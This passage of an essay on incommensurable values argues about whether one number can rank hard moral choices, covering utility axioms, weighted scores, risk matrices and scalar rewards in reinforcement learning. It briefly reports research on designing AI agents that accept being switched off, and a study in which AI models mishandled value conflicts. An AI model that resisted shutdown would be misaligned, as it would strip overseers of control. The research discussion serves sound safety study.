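The argument applies only where people can balance one respect against another, and this limit matters for scoring. If the only rule for ranking two outcomes is that one is better if somebody gains and nobody loses, then an outcome that gives two people 10 and 9 units of well-being is incomparable with one that gives them 9 and 10. Raising the 9 in the second outcome to 10 makes it better than the first. Chang accepts that in this case a small change in one respect makes an incomparable pair comparable.

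Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, argues that the chaining argument is a disguised sorites. If "comparable" is vague, each step along the line of sculptors will seem harmless even though the steps together lead to a false conclusion. Elson thinks this also explains why the claim about tiny differences is so appealing.

Others complain that it is unclear what parity is. Chang has compared it to a distance without a direction, such as the 345 air miles between London and Glasgow, which are the same whichever city you start from. In *Parity Defined in Terms of Betterness*, Carlson (2007) replies that an item can have more or less goodness, whereas distance is a relation between places and no city has more of it than another. If the difference between two artists isn't a difference in how good they are, parity begins to look like incomparability again.

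Carlson therefore defines parity using only the relation "better than". Suppose neither Mozart nor Michelangelo is better than the other. They are on a par if some third item is better than Mozart but not better than Michelangelo, and anything better than that item is also better than Michelangelo. This definition makes parity logically coherent, but Carlson doesn't argue that any two things are actually on a par.

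Griffin and Parfit had earlier proposed that such options are *roughly* equal. In Parfit's example, a poet and a novelist compete for a prize and neither is worse than the other. A second poet is slightly better than the first, yet not better than the novelist. Parfit thought the comparison itself was imprecise, with no exact gap between the candidates, and that the imprecision was "part of what we would know if we knew the full facts". This matches how people talk about prizes and careers. But Parfit also denied that the imprecision is any kind of vagueness, either in words or in the world, which makes it hard to say what it is. Chang reads rough equality as the claim that one item is better, but not by an exact amount. On that reading the items can still be ranked, and a score could report the ranking.

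### Are hard comparisons just vague?

In *Incommensurateness Is Vagueness* (2022), a chapter in Andersson and Herlitz's *Value Incommensurability*, the philosopher John Broome attributes these cases to ordinary vagueness. He uses a standard account on which a vague word has many acceptable precise versions, called sharpenings, and a claim is definitely true only if it is true on all of them. For Sartre's student, each sharpening of "better" would set exactly how safe the journey must be for leaving to be better than staying. If the journey is very safe, leaving is better on every sharpening. At middling levels of safety, leaving is better on some sharpenings but not on others, so it is neither definitely better nor definitely not better.

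The small-improvement argument then fails to show that anything is incommensurable, because premises 1 and 3 aren't definitely true. The dollar assumption also fails, because every sharpening has some point at which a dollar changes the result of the comparison, though that point differs between sharpenings.

Broome once argued, more ambitiously, that vagueness leaves no room for true incommensurability. His argument relied on the collapsing principle: if X is definitely not better than Y, but Y is not definitely not better than X, then Y is definitely better than X. The thought was that Y has the higher standing, so it must be better. Elson showed in *Borderline Cases and the Collapsing Principle* that the principle leads to a contradiction whenever there is a borderline case. Broome's chapter retells one of Elson's examples, in which a traveller's only preference is for large countries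 over others. Ireland is definitely not large, China definitely is, and France is borderline. Ireland is definitely not a better destination than France, but France might be better than Ireland, so the principle makes France definitely better, which requires France to be definitely large. But the same reasoning about France and China makes France definitely not large.

Broome now accepts that the collapsing principle isn't always true and offers weaker arguments for the vagueness view. One is that the case for leaving seems to grow steadily as the journey gets safer. Vagueness accounts for this, because leaving is better on more and more ways of making "better" precise. If the options were truly incommensurable, there would be a middle range where leaving is definitely neither better nor worse, and added safety within that range would make no difference. Broome admits that this argument isn't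 conclusive. Elson, in *Incommensurability as Vagueness*, also defends the vagueness view without the collapsing principle, arguing that vagueness can explain most of what is puzzling about hard comparisons. The view is also economical, since everyone already accepts that words are vague.

Chang's main objection concerns how people settle borderline cases. If Herbert is borderline bald and someone must classify him as bald or not bald, flipping a coin is fine. But flipping a coin would be wholly inappropriate for deciding whether keeping a particular promise is morally better than making many people very happy, because two people who disagreed about this would have something real to argue about.

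The contrast between borderline baldness and hard moral comparisons is less sharp than it looks. A tax office that gave relief to bald men would need reasons for its cut-off, too. Chang sets such cases aside by asking how to classify Herbert, who is borderline bald, when nothing depends on the answer. But something nearly always depends on which of two acts is morally better, so the stakes may explain why people are reluctant to decide by flipping a coin. Chang replies that people are also reluctant when the question is trivial, such as which of two china patterns is prettier, though the intuition is weaker there. Chang also concedes that evaluative words might have a special kind of vagueness that people can't settle arbitrarily, and asks defenders of the vagueness view to explain it.

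### The argument from ordinary language

Dorr and colleagues argue that the rules for words like "better" and "healthier" guarantee full comparability, so if two things can be assessed for goodness at all, one is at least as good as the other. Applied to preferences, this is the completeness assumption of decision theory. Their evidence is that certain inferences seem valid to any competent speaker. For example, if Taylor's paper isn't as good as Kyle's, then Kyle's is better. This inference would fail if the papers were incomparable, because Taylor's wouldn't be as good as Kyle's, but Kyle's wouldn't be better either.

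A second pattern is a stronger objection to incomparability. If Kara is healthy and Sam isn't, then Kara is healthier than Sam. Suppose, likewise, that any good career is better than any career that isn't good. In a series of musical careers, each paying $10 a year more than the last, some are good and some aren't, so at some point a good one comes right after one that isn't. According to the small-improvement argument, some legal career is incomparable with both. But if that legal career is good, it is better than the lower-paid musical career, and if it isn't, it is worse than the higher-paid one. Either way, it is comparable with one of them. Believers in incomparability must therefore either hold that hard cases disappear, for no clear reason, around the line between good and not good, or reject the very natural inference that a good career is better than one that isn't.

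*In defense of value incomparability* (Risberg and Carlson, 2024) answers the arguments based on this inference, which does seem the right step to challenge. A career might count as good because it meets some standard, but that doesn't obviously make it better than every career that falls short in some quite different way. More generally, an inference can sound valid merely because it holds in nearly every case people discuss.

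Even if the linguistic argument succeeds, it doesn't establish whether hard comparisons involve ignorance or vagueness. Dorr and colleagues think that "A is at least as good as B, or B is at least as good as A" can be true even when the words are vague. One half of the sentence is true on every way of making the words precise, but which half may vary. So full comparability doesn't guarantee that there is a definite ranking to discover.

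### What the views mean for someone who must print one number

The hospital's office can vary its weights to see how much they matter. Suppose it keeps the weight for fairness at 0.2 and considers any weight for harm from 0.4 to 0.6 reasonable.

| Weights for harm and consent | Request A | Request B | More worrying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 and 0.4 | 36 | 26 | A |
| 0.5 and 0.3 | 29 | 29 | Neither |
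| 0.6 and 0.2 | 22 | 32 | B |

If Raz or Chang is right about these requests, any pair of scores ranks them falsely, whether the office scores A higher, B higher or both the same. Parity, unlike incomparability, leaves the office a true comparison to report, but no pair of scores can express it.

On the vagueness view, scores of 36 and 26 are falsely precise because they rest on one acceptable weighting when there are others. Rough equality, as Parfit understood it, leads to much the same objection. The office could print ranges instead, 22 to 36 for A and 26 to 32 for B, but overlapping ranges don't prove that a comparison is hard. A request identical to A except for a harm rating of 20 instead of 10 would score from 28 to 40. That range overlaps with A's, even though the new request is worse than A on every weighting. To tell whether a comparison is hard, the office has to compare the requests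 under one set of weights at a time and see whether their order changes.

If the ignorance view is right, the score is an estimate of a true moral ranking, and better evidence about the weights could improve it. This is the most encouraging view for a designer, but nobody has independent access to the true ranking, so the office can't measure how far off its estimates are.

Every view gives reason to doubt the tie at 29. The tie is false if the requests are incomparable or on a par, and too exact if they are only roughly equal. On the vagueness view, it holds for only one weighting in the range. If there is a hidden ranking, an exact tie between two such different requests would be a remarkable coincidence. The office therefore has little reason to believe that very different cases are equally bad when a formula gives them the same score.

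Comparing each request with a fixed threshold, rather than with other requests, may still rank them. With weights of 0.4 and 0.4, the office sends the records for request B and holds request A for review. If "acceptable" works the way Dorr and colleagues think "healthy" does, the office has ranked B above A. Someone who thinks the two requests are incommensurable can accept the threshold only as a rule about which files a person must read, not as a judgment about which request is worse.

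## What does the mathematics say a single number cannot express?

Philosophers disagree about whether the hospital's requests A and B have a true ranking, but we can prove what a formula does to their ratings. Some losses occur with any single number, while others occur only when the formula adds the ratings, and a different formula avoids them.

### Many profiles, one total

If the hospital's staff rate harm, consent and fairness in whole numbers from 0 to 100, they can describe a request in 1,030,301 ways. The formula $0.5h + 0.3c + 0.2f$ reduces these to 999 possible scores. A score of 29 can come from 1,307 different combinations. One has a harm rating of 58 and zeros for consent and fairness. Another has a harm rating of 0, a fairness rating of 1 and a consent rating of 96, which means nearly every patient refused. Someone who sees only the score can't tell these requests apart.

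The office can store all three ratings in one number by writing them side by side. Request A's ratings of 10, 80 and 0 become 010080000, and anyone can read them back. But if the office ranks requests by the size of this number, consent and fairness matter only when requests have the same harm rating, so the ranking doesn't make the trade-offs the office wanted.

### A score ranks every pair

Since numbers can always be ranked, anyone who reads a score as a measure of how good the options are is committed to completeness.

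Completeness is also one of the four axioms in the best-known theorem about utility, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. The theorem is about choices between lotteries, which are gambles with known odds.

- Completeness: of any two lotteries, one is at least as good as the other.
- Transitivity: if p is at least as good as q, and q is at least as good as r, then p is at least as good as r.
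- Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third one, at the same odds, doesn't change which is better.
- Continuity: if q ranks between p and r, some mixture of p and r is exactly as good as q.

Someone's preferences satisfy all four exactly when a single utility function always gives the lottery they prefer the higher expected utility.

In 1962 the mathematician Robert Aumann called completeness "perhaps the most questionable" of these axioms (quoted in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*, 2023). *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom* (2021) says he doubted it even as a standard for ideal reasoners. *Constructive Decision Theory* (2009) reports the usual defence, that people do make choices in the end. But a choice under pressure may not reveal a preference. AI companies commonly train chatbots on people's forced choices between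 pairs of answers. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) proves that someone who must choose between answers she can't compare will look irrational to the system, because she may pick differently the next time.

Economists can represent incomplete preferences with a set of utility functions $U$ instead of one:

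$$x \succeq y \iff u(x) \ge u(y) \text{ for every } u \text{ in } U$$

If the functions rank a pair differently, the pair has no overall ranking. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok showed in *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* that, under mild technical conditions, preferences over lotteries have a representation of this kind if they satisfy the standard axioms other than completeness.

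Suppose a clinic has one course of a painkiller and two patients, either of whom would gain ten pain-free days from it. Plan A gives it to the first patient and plan B to the second, so A is (10, 0) and B is (0, 10). The doctor considers any weight from 0.4 to 0.6 on the first patient reasonable, with the rest on the second. At 0.4, A scores 4 and B scores 6, while at 0.6 the scores are reversed, so the plans have no ranking. If A improves to (11, 0), it scores higher than the old A at every weight, but at 0.4 it scores 4.4, still below B, so it still has no ranking against B. Raz's example of the lawyer and the clarinettist has this pattern, and no single score can reproduce it.

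A single score may still correctly order every pair that does have a ranking. Whichever weight the doctor picks from her range, the improved plan scores higher than the old one, as it should. The problem is that the score also ranks A against B, or makes them equal, and she can't tell from the number which rankings depend on the weight she picked.

### The plan that no weights select

The clinic could also split the course between the two patients. Half a course works less than half as well as a full one, and each patient gains four days, so plan C is (4, 4). C is Pareto-optimal, which means no alternative is better for one patient without being worse for the other.

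If the first patient has weight $w$ and the second has weight $1-w$, plan A scores $10w$, B scores $10(1-w)$, and C scores 4 whatever $w$ is. For C to win, $10w$ and $10(1-w)$ would both have to be below 4, but they add up to 10, so at least one of them is 5 or more. A doctor who thinks C is the fairest plan therefore cannot select it with any non-negative weights, except in the useless case where both are zero and all three plans tie.

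On a graph, C lies below the straight line from A to B. A weighted sum can select only options on the outer edge of the available set, so no choice of weights selects C. If half a course gave each patient six days, C would lie above the line, and any weight between 0.4 and 0.6 would select it.

The weighted sum has a reasonable defence if the doctor tosses a coin between A and B and cares only about each patient's prospects before the toss. Each patient then gets five days on average, which is more than C offers either of them, so the doctor loses nothing by missing C. But one patient always gets nothing after the toss, so the defence fails if the doctor cares about how the two end up.

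### Trade-offs that depend on something else

The Government Analysis Function warns against weighted sums when the trade-off between two considerations depends on a third. Suppose software X has a harm rating of 30 and a fairness rating of 10, while software Y has 20 and 40, so X is more dangerous but fairer. With the hospital's weights, these ratings contribute 17 points for X and 18 for Y. If the patients' answers about consent are the same for both, consent adds the same amount to each score, so X is one point better whether every patient agreed or every patient refused.

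An additive score cannot make the trade-off between harm and fairness depend on consent, even if it replaces fixed weights with curves, because the consent term cancels in any comparison between options with the same level of consent. Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa's textbook *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976) is the classic treatment of when adding is legitimate.

The conditions for adding ratings are stricter when outcomes are uncertain. If a program has even odds of getting the worst possible ratings for both harm and fairness or perfect ratings for both, its expected score is $(70 + 0)/2$, or 35. If it is certain to have exactly one of the two faults, with even odds of which, its expected score is $(50 + 20)/2$, also 35. Someone who thinks the faults are worse together, say because the leaks would hit the patients whom the software already treats badly, can't express this by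 adding. Adding requires indifference between the two gambles, which decision analysts call additive independence.

Benavoli and colleagues find the same problem in designing an AI agent that people can switch off. If preferences about shutdown and about the agent's task are independent, utility is the sum of a term for each, and they show that no agent that maximises this sum is both useful and reliably willing to shut down. But whether a person wants the agent to shut down plainly depends on whether she has told it to.

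The hospital could repair its formula by adding $0.002hc$, a term that gives danger more weight the more patients refused. The lower score wins, so X would then win by 17 to 18 with full consent and lose by 53 to 52 with none. The formula would still yield a single number, but each pair of considerations might need such a term. Three considerations form three pairs, and ten form 45.

### Arithmetic on labels

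Many scoring forms start from words such as low, medium and high. The words have an order, but the step from low to medium isn't necessarily as large as the step from medium to high. If hazard X is high on severity and low on likelihood, while hazard Y is medium on both, which one scores higher can depend on the numbers assigned to the words.

| Numbers for low, medium, high | Hazard X | Hazard Y | Higher total |
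|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 4 | 4 | Neither |
| 1, 2, 4 | 5 | 4 | X |
| 1, 3, 4 | 5 | 6 | Y |

All three numberings keep the words in the same order, so the ranking depends on which numbering people choose, often without noticing. Multiplying the numbers doesn't avoid this problem. The bank score from *Recursive Governance* multiplies impact by an autonomy rating from 1 to 5, which makes an agent rated 4 count as twice as autonomous as one rated 2. The bank can't justify that ratio if the ratings only put agents in order.

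In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox raised related objections to risk matrices, the coloured grids that combine a likelihood band with a severity band. A matrix can rate the smaller of two risks higher. Suppose each scale runs from 0 to 1 and has two bands that meet at 0.5. A risk with a probability of 0.55 and a severity of 0.55 falls in the worst cell, though its expected harm is only about 0.30. A risk with a probability of 0.45 and a severity of 0.95 falls in a milder cell, with an expected harm of about 0.43.

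Ratings can safely be added if they share a real unit, such as pain-free days. A rule that uses only the worst label, like the one Liu and colleagues use for AI agents, also gives the same answer however the labels are numbered, provided that "high" means something comparable on each dimension.

### The dispute over scalar reward

AI researchers have argued about whether a single number can express every goal since the computer scientist Richard Sutton stated the reward hypothesis in 2004. In reinforcement learning, an agent receives a number called a reward at each step and learns to collect as much reward as possible over time. Sutton's hypothesis is that all goals and purposes amount to maximising the expected total of one such number. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) point out in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* that anyone who accepts the hypothesis can set an agent only goals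 under which any two experiences can be compared.

In *Reward is Enough* (2021), David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Sutton went further and proposed that maximising reward could account for intelligence. They recognised that agents have several objectives but wrote that one reward can represent "weighted combinations of objectives". In *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021), Vamplew, Smith and colleagues replied that weighted combinations miss options placed like plan C. Silver and his co-authors also preferred a general method to special methods for handling several objectives. Vamplew and colleagues answered that the single reward is the special case, since it is a list of rewards with one entry. They accepted that one reward may be enough for abilities such as imitation. Their most practical point is that an agent that has learned about each objective separately can adapt quickly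 when priorities change, whereas an agent that has seen only totals has to learn again.

*Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) notes that a fixed formula can merge hunger, thirst and other drives into one number, and that if their weights vary with the situation, a designer can include the situation in what the agent observes. Having many drives therefore doesn't by itself rule out a single number. Goals with limits, such as gathering food while keeping danger below a set level, are harder to express this way.

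Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, found exactly when the hypothesis holds for Markov rewards, which depend only on the agent's latest experience. The goal must satisfy the four axioms above and a fifth about how delay affects value. Goals with limits can violate these axioms. Suppose a robotaxi firm wants as many trips as possible while keeping its average daily risk at or below 3 units. Careful driving gives 10 trips at a risk of 3, and fast driving gives 14 trips at a risk of 5, so the firm prefers careful driving. If there is a 50% chance that the car spends the day in the garage, careful driving averages 5 trips at a risk of 1.5, and fast driving averages 7 trips at a risk of 2.5. Both are then within the limit, so the firm prefers fast driving. This reversal violates the independence axiom, so no single reward can express the firm's goal.

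The example is also a reason to doubt the goal, because the chance of spending a day in the garage is a poor reason to drive dangerously on other days. EthicAR's cap on average ethical cost has the same structure. Limiting the risk of each drive would avoid the reversal, though no car can guarantee zero risk.

In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) proved that if a Markov reward ranks every policy (every way of behaving) just as some rule for combining the rewards for several objectives does, then a weighted sum of those rewards also produces that ranking. So, except in trivial cases, no Markov reward can make an agent put one objective strictly first or judge each policy by the objective it does worst on. Nor can a Markov reward express the standard formulas for risk aversion at the discount rates designers normally use, which contradicts a claim in "Reward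 is Enough" that one reward can represent risk-averse utilities.

Some of these failures come from a lack of memory. Suppose a robot must water a cactus on exactly one of two days. The reward for watering must be positive on each day, or doing nothing would be at least as good as watering on that day alone. But then watering on both days earns the most. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) describes a general theorem from 2021 that covers this case. It states that in any finite environment, there is at least one division of policies into good and bad that no Markov reward can express. In the cactus example, the problem disappears if the robot can observe whether it has already watered the cactus.

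Memory also helps with fairness. If an agent gives two patients pain-free days one at a time, and its goal is for the worse-off patient to have as many as possible, it needs to track each patient's total. The designer can then reward each rise in the lower total. If the first patient has had three days and the second has had two, a day for the second earns 1 and a day for the first earns 0. The rewards add up to the worse-off patient's final total, so a single number can express this goal.

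Memory doesn't let a single number express strict priority. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, study agents for which any chance of a particular disaster, however small, makes an option worse than every safe one. Such preferences violate the continuity axiom. If a disaster counts as minus a million and saving a minute counts as 1, an agent with a single utility function will accept a one-in-two-million chance of disaster to save a minute. A larger penalty only shrinks the chance it accepts. Shakerinava and colleagues instead use two numbers and compare the second only when the first is tied.

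Even when no gambles are involved, no single score of any form can represent strict priority between two ratings that can take any value from 0 to 1. Each level of the first rating would need its own interval of scores to reflect differences in the second, and these intervals couldn't overlap. Each interval would therefore contain a fraction that no other interval contains, but there are more levels between 0 and 1 than there are fractions. On a computer, which stores ratings to a limited number of digits, a weighted sum can represent strict priority if the first rating's weight is large enough.

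In *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026), Bao, Huang and colleagues apply the debate to AI training, arguing that a weighted sum lets a high score for helpfulness offset a severe safety violation. They tested four models on 91 prompts involving conflicting values, disagreement between groups or missing information, and judged that only 13.7% of the responses handled the difficulty properly. The test doesn't show that single rewards caused the failures, because it includes no models trained another way for comparison. *LEMUR* (2026) instead learns a separate reward from each stream of human feedback, and a set of policies that balance those rewards differently.

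### Can some other formula save the single number?

Multiplying the two patients' gains gives A and B a score of 0 and C a score of 16. Using the smaller gain as the score gives A and B 0 and C 4. Both formulas select C, so a single number can identify C as the best option even though a weighted sum misses it. But the doctor has to know which formula to use, and she may have picked one of these because she already thought C was best.

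For any fixed choice, we can construct a score after the fact that ranks it highest, by giving the chosen option 1 and every other option 0. Skalse and Abate note that, similarly, in reinforcement learning, if a policy always takes the same action in the same state, some reward makes it the best policy. They think this is too weak a test, because training in a complex environment rarely finds the best policy, so the reward must also rank the imperfect ones correctly. Such a score also can't help the doctor decide what to do, because she can write it down only after she has decided.

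Spizzirri (2026) objects in *The Specification Trap* that a system that keeps the considerations apart must still act, and that to pick one Pareto-optimal option it must use implicit weights, choose arbitrarily or ask a person. This list is incomplete, because a doctor who picks C by looking at the worse-off patient does none of these, and no weights would have led her to C. But in using that rule she takes a position on how the patients' gains compare, so she hasn't avoided judging between them.

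### Do incomplete preferences lead to losses?

A money-pump argument is meant to show that certain preferences are irrational because someone who has them can end up paying for what she could have kept for free. Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) presents one against incomplete preferences. Applied to the doctor, the argument starts with her holding the supplies for plan A and knowing in advance which offers a supplier will make.

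1. The supplier offers to exchange A for B. She ranks neither above the other, so accepting seems permissible.
2. The supplier then offers to exchange B for A-minus, which is plan A with one day less, or (9, 0). At a weight of 0.4 on the first patient, A-minus scores 3.6 and B scores 6. At 0.6, A-minus scores 5.4 and B scores 4. Again she ranks neither above the other, so accepting seems permissible.
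3. She ends up with (9, 0), though she could have kept (10, 0), which is better at every weight she considers reasonable.

The standard answer is that she doesn't have to take the second offer. She can keep B, which is no worse than A, and refuse anything worse than an option she has already turned down. If she follows that rule, the supplier gains nothing.

Gustafsson replies that A shouldn't matter once it is gone, because only the options still open should guide a choice. Letting A count would mean caring about sunk costs. On this view, taking A-minus at the second step can't be irrational. Since the two exchanges together are irrational, the first must be the mistake, even if the doctor would have stopped at B. Gustafsson bases the rest of the case for completeness on this result. *There are no coherence theorems*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, emphasises that such conclusions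 aren't theorems, because they depend on substantive assumptions that may be false.

The assumption about ignoring the past looks weakest here. Honouring a sunk cost is foolish because it makes people choose a worse option over a better one. The doctor's rule never makes her do that, since it only settles her choice between B and A-minus, and she thinks neither is better than the other. A clinic that keeps records can follow the rule easily. The money pump does show that someone with incomplete preferences needs such a rule, because choosing whatever seems permissible at each step can leave them worse off.

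The three plans also illustrate a different difficulty, which comes from a dominance argument. Suppose the doctor refuses to weigh the patients against each other and treats every weight from 0 to 1 as reasonable. Then neither A nor B is better than C, because A scores lower than C when the first patient's weight is small and B scores lower than C when it is large. But a coin toss between A and B has an expected score of 5 at every weight, against 4 for C. If she ranks one gamble above another exactly when its expected score is higher at every weight, she must prefer the toss to C, even though she knows it will give her a plan she doesn't think is better than C.

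This can't happen with complete preferences that satisfy independence, because then if neither A nor B is better than C, a toss between A and B isn't either. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* proves more generally that when incomplete preferences cover a rich enough range of options, independence conflicts with the principle that one gamble is better than another only if some outcome of the first is better than some outcome of the second. The doctor could avoid the conflict by accepting completeness. She could also give up independence and judge a gamble partly by how its outcomes compare one by one, in which case she may decline the toss and split the course.

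## What can a correct ranking still leave out?

A clinic plans to give a patient an injection for back pain that has a 1-in-10,000 chance of killing her. She understands the risk and wants the injection. The clinic also plans to burn its waste in an old incinerator, and would spend the money this saves on physiotherapy that relieves another patient's pain as well as the injection would. The fumes have a 1-in-10,000 chance of killing a man who lives next door. Nobody has asked him, and he gains nothing. The two acts therefore have the same expected harm, 0.0001 deaths, and the same total benefit.

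The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson describes a traditional criterion of risk analysis, under which a risk is acceptable if the total benefits outweigh the total risks. By this criterion, the clinic must accept both acts or neither. But van de Poel (2025) points out in *Acceptable risk under moral uncertainty* that consent and the distribution of risks and benefits matter too.

The clinic can include consent and benefit in its score, where lower is better. Suppose it gives an act 10 points for every 1-in-10,000 chance of a death, 30 more if the people at risk haven't consented, and 20 more if they don't benefit. The injection scores 10 and the incinerator 60, so the clinic now ranks them as most people would. But staff who see only the two numbers can still miss important information, such as why the incinerator scores worse.

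### Does every option wrong someone?

Suppose the waste is infectious, and the only alternative to burning it is storing it beside a ward, which would expose patients to four times the total risk. The patients haven't agreed to this and wouldn't gain from it. Storing scores 90 and burning scores 60, which correctly ranks burning as the better choice. Nussbaum (2000), in *The Costs of Tragedy*, calls "what shall we do?" the obvious question, and we can answer it by comparing the scores. She adds a tragic question, which is whether any option is free from serious moral wrongdoing.

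A score of 60 doesn't show whether an option wrongs anyone. An operation with a 6-in-10,000 chance of death also scores 60, but it wrongs nobody if the patient understands the risk, wants the operation and stands to benefit. Asking on the form whom each option would wrong would detect tragic choices more reliably than a warning that appears whenever even the best option scores above 50. That warning would appear for the incinerator, but also for a willing patient choosing between two dangerous operations that score 60 and 90.

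Nussbaum has a practical reason for asking whether every option wrongs someone. People who notice that every option does have a reason to change the circumstances, in this case by buying a cleaner incinerator. A clinic that notices only that burning was better than storing may go on burning for years. She argues that cost-benefit analysis often hides tragic situations by leading people to think that the obvious question, which option to choose, is the only one that matters. This is a claim about how the method affects the people who use it, since a clinic can do the arithmetic and still ask both questions.

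The philosopher Bernard Williams discussed the Greek tragedy in which Agamemnon sacrifices his daughter so that his fleet can sail to Troy. Fives (2023) explains that, on Williams's reading, Agamemnon does wrong whatever he chooses and is left with regret. Critics object that such a conflict can't arise, because someone who does what he has most reason to do has done nothing wrong. Williams thought this objection treated moral claims too much like beliefs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Bernard Williams*, he held that rationality requires us to see conflicts between beliefs as ultimately eliminable, but doesn't require us to see ethical conflicts that way. If two beliefs contradict each other, at least one is false and we can drop it, whereas a moral claim outweighed by a stronger one may still be a good claim.

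A correct ranking can still leave out what philosophers call a moral remainder, which is what someone still owes or regrets after the best available choice has wronged another person. The clinic might owe the man next door a warning, regular health checks, and an apology and compensation if he falls ill.

People who side with Williams's critics can accept most of these duties. In an example from the philosopher Joel Feinberg, a hiker caught in a blizzard breaks into an empty cabin and burns the furniture to stay alive. The hiker acts rightly but still owes the owner for the furniture. So even if tragic conflicts are impossible, the right choice can create a duty to compensate the people it harms.

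The two acts also call for different responses if they go wrong. Sussman (2014) describes remorse as recognizing that one has acted wrongly, which motivates one to make amends. Bystanders can't rationally feel it, since they have nothing to make amends for. Staff who burned the waste to save money should feel remorse if the fumes kill the man. If the injection kills the patient, the doctor isn't at fault but may well feel what Williams called agent-regret. This too belongs only to the person who acted, but it doesn't presume fault.

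Adding a term to the score would help little here. An extra 15 points for unmet duties would make burning look worse but wouldn't show whom to warn. A record kept alongside the score would help much more if it listed the person, the reason for the complaint, what the clinic owes and who will see to it. This would keep the clinic from forgetting the man, provided that someone opens the record after the decision.

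### Limits that don't work as weights

If missing consent carries a fixed penalty of 30 points, a large enough benefit will always outweigh the man's refusal. Many people think consent works differently. Robert Nozick argued in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that rights are side constraints, which limit what people may do in pursuit of any goal, including reducing violations of rights. If a blackmailer will poison two strangers unless the clinic poisons its neighbour, poisoning the neighbour scores better on a count of violations, because it leads to one instead of two, but a side constraint still rules it out.

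The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* (2002) sets out the philosopher Warren Quinn's argument for this view. If others may harm a man whenever they gain more than he loses, then what happens to his body depends on the balance of gains and losses, and he has no real say in it. With the clinic's penalty, his refusal changes the decision only when the other considerations favour burning by less than 30 points. *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* objects that Quinn shows only that some of a person's wishes must take priority, not why these should be wishes not to suffer harm. That is a fair criticism of the argument as a foundation for rights, but it doesn't justify a weight so low that refusals rarely matter.

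The strongest reply is to describe consequences more broadly. The economist Amartya Sen argued in "Rights and Agency" (1982) that respect for rights can be part of what makes an outcome good, and that people may evaluate an outcome differently depending on their own part in it. From the clinic's position, an outcome in which the clinic has poisoned someone can be worse than one in which a blackmailer has poisoned two people. The clinic can score the outcomes accordingly, and poisoning the one person will then rank below refusing.

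Numbers can even represent an absolute ban if the lesser value levels off. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the value of saving lives never exceeds 100, while killing an innocent person counts as minus 1,000. A certain killing is then never justified, but a risk of up to 10% can be acceptable if it saves enough people. But once a plan already saves a great many people, saving another thousand lives barely changes its score.

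On these figures, a 1-in-10,000 chance of killing the neighbour carries a penalty of only 0.1 points, so small benefits would justify the fumes. Whether that is too permissive depends on what the wrong is. If it is the man's death, a small chance of it may deserve a small penalty. But some philosophers think that exposing people recklessly wrongs them even if no harm follows. This is hard to capture in orthodox expected utility theory, because the value of an outcome there doesn't depend on how likely that outcome or any other was. We can include "the clinic exposed him without asking" in the description of the outcome, but this blurs the line between how bad an outcome is and how likely it was.

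Sen's approach therefore largely succeeds if the aim is to get the ranking right. But a correct ranking doesn't mean that the numbers explain it. If the man asks why the clinic may not poison him, "because we set the penalty at 1,000" only describes the software and doesn't give him a reason, such as "because you haven't agreed."

Weights also misrepresent what Joseph Raz called exclusionary reasons, which are reasons not to act on certain other reasons. In *Practical Reason and Norms* (1975), he imagines a man, Colin, who has promised his wife to consider only their son's interests when deciding about the boy's education. If an expensive school would prevent Colin from leaving his job to write a book, the promise requires him to leave the book out of his decision, however much he wants to write it.

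The neighbour's refusal might likewise rule out considering the clinic's savings but not a danger to patients. Suppose the risk to him counts for 10 points against burning, while the savings count for 60 in favour and preventing an infection for 40. Staff who ignore the savings won't burn waste for money, but they will burn it to prevent an infection, because 40 is more than 10. No fixed weight for the refusal gives both results, because the refusal and the risk together would have to total more than 60 points to outweigh the savings, but less than 40 to allow burning to prevent an infection.

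A conditional rule gives both results by setting the savings to zero whenever the neighbour refuses, and the clinic can still add everything up afterwards. So a score can accommodate an exclusionary reason, but only if someone has worked out in advance what that reason excludes.

### When one factor changes another

The clinic's penalty for missing consent is the same in every case. In *The additive fallacy*, Kagan (1988) warned against this approach, which assumes that an act's moral status is the sum of separate contributions from each factor.

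Kagan criticized a style of argument made famous by James Rachels. In Rachels's example, Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath. Jones plans to do the same, but finds the boy already unconscious under the water and lets him die. Smith seems no worse than Jones, so Rachels concluded that killing is in itself no worse than letting die. Kagan replied, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that in other pairs of cases killing seems far worse. If each pair revealed the fixed contribution of killing, we could prove both that killing is worse and that it isn't. Kagan also asked why anyone should expect moral factors to combine by addition rather than, say, multiplication.

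The parts of consent depend on each other, so their values can't simply be added. Suppose the clinic splits its penalty into 15 points if the patient hasn't signed and 15 if nobody has told her about the risk of death. A patient who signs without being told gets a 15-point penalty, as if she had given half of a valid consent, but without that information her signature does almost nothing to make her consent valid.

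In *A dilemma for reasons additivity*, Keeling examines what a sum of reasons can represent when each factor is either present or absent. In one case, a witness should confirm a story only if doing so would be both honest and just. In another, someone has promised his grandmother to give to the homeless, and giving would also be kind, and either reason alone is enough. Keeling proves that if the pass mark is zero, a sum can represent only one of these patterns, and which one depends on whether a total of exactly zero counts as a pass. A clinic can set a different pass mark for each type of case, but Keeling objects that something other than the reasons must then determine which mark applies.

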